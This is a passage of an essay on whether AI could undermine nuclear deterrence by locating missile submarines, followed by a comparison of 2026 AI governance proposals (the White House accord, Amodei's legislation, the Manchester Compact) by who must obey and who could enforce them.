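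Nuclear materials also started out in the hands of states. Manhattan Project scientists worked in secret for the American government, whereas private companies lead in AI. Some of these companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, for anyone to download. Although treaties can reduce the number of missiles, they cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

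### If AI can find the submarines

AI might also end the nuclear peace. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that whether nuclear deterrence survives matters more than which country wins the AI race. If deterrence survives, the winner will not rule the world, because its rivals can still destroy it. If deterrence fails, the winner could demand tribute or annex territory, and countries that expect this may take desperate risks.

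The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib are unsure which will happen. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that superintelligent AI would use sensors to find an enemy's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. Goldstein and Salib answer that nuclear weapons are old, simple machines not connected to the internet. Submarines are small in a vast ocean, and churning seawater limits the distance at which any listener, however intelligent, can detect an engine.

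An attacker would also need to be nearly perfect. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each one before it can fire. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 60 per cent chance of sinking all ten. To raise that to 99 per cent, it needs a 99.9 per cent chance against each. A single surviving American submarine with 20 missiles and four warheads on each could destroy 80 targets. The chances may not be independent, because a new sensor might find all the submarines or none. That would improve the odds of sinking all ten, but the attacker could not be sure how well the sensor worked until the war had started.

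The essay from the Modern War Institute adds that AI can help the side that is hiding. Swarms of underwater drones could imitate the sound of a submarine, and false images could mislead the enemy's satellites. It predicts a faster version of the old contest between hiders and finders, in which any lead would be brief and hard to measure. This uncertainty might discourage a first strike, or it might drive both sides to spy more aggressively and build more weapons.

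The danger therefore begins well before anyone can reliably find the submarines. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a frightened government might let more officers launch its missiles, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless it regularly receives a signal not to. A weaker state might hide a stockpile in a remote place and threaten to detonate it all at once, which would ruin the climate for everybody. Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system that passes on launch authority if an attack cuts off the leadership. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would strike automatically if an attack endangered its command system. Each of these measures protects deterrence against AI but makes an accidental nuclear war more likely.

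If some country did overcome its rivals' deterrents, it could create a world state by a route that Deudney thought nuclear weapons had closed. It could conquer its rivals or disarm them without bloodshed, as Forethought imagines. This would support the Leviathan argument in one respect, since AI would have supplied the common power that Hobbes wanted. But the transition would be the most dangerous one available, because every other nuclear state would have a reason to act before it lost the ability to retaliate. The country would also hold a monopoly on power, at least at first, and nobody else could make it replace that monopoly with a better arrangement.

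Nuclear deterrence could protect a great power's homeland without protecting its friends. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk its own destruction to defend it. A country with far better AI might repeatedly win wars like that while leaving its nuclear rivals alone.

### Who would enforce the current proposals

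The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. Only the race between the two countries resembles the nuclear order. The American companies already have a government above them that can tax them, fine them and shut them down, so if nobody controls their race, it is because that government has chosen not to.

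Its main step so far has been voluntary. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". The accord leaves the companies in control of their own systems and relies on their promises to be careful.

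Amodei wants laws as well. In June 2026 he wrote that the release of a model that fails high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In September he proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with an employee's access, as supervisors do in some banks, and committed Anthropic to this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit the evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the most advanced development generally.

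For the companies, this would be ordinary government. On relations between countries, Amodei is closer to the arms controllers of the 1970s. He rejects a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. The United States negotiated with the Soviet Union over missiles while it and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to it. But this combination gives China an obvious reason to suspect that the safety talks are meant to keep it behind.

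Calls for limits also meet suspicion at home. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition. He objects to letting the industry police itself and thinks Amodei already has too much power. A leader in the competition who proposes limits may be sincere and still benefit if the limits preserve everyone's current position. The nuclear powers had the same conflict of interest when they wrote the NPT. Karpf's objection counts more against voluntary pacing than against legislation, because a law would give the decision to people whom voters can remove. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

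At the UN in September 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for a single set of global standards for the most advanced AI. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Trump had told the same meeting hours earlier that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence. On 30 November, Burnham said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should report risks and incidents; independent experts should check developers' work; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

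The table sorts the main proposals by who would have to obey and who could make them.

| Proposal | Who would have to obey | Who could compel them |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies | Nobody |
| Amodei's legislation | Companies under American law | The US government |
| Manchester Compact | Governments that agree to it, and their developers | Each government at home, and nobody above them |
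| Sabotage deterrence (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Any state that seeks dominance | Its rivals, by force |
| Coalition AGI project (Forethought) | Its members, and possibly the whole world | The coalition |
| Strong global governance (Bostrom) | Every state | A world institution |

No government is proposing anything like a world state, and the two plans of November 2026 need much less authority than Baruch asked for. Amodei's plan could work without a new international body, but it would bind only one side of the race between countries. Burnham's plan could cover both sides, since the United States and China belong to the G20, but he mentioned no penalties and no body to impose them when he announced it. His plan resembles Gromyko's draft of 1946 in putting the shared principle first. Unlike Gromyko, Burnham also wants independent checks from the start and does not ask anyone to give up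 what they have already built.

The United States and China have at least agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit missiles.
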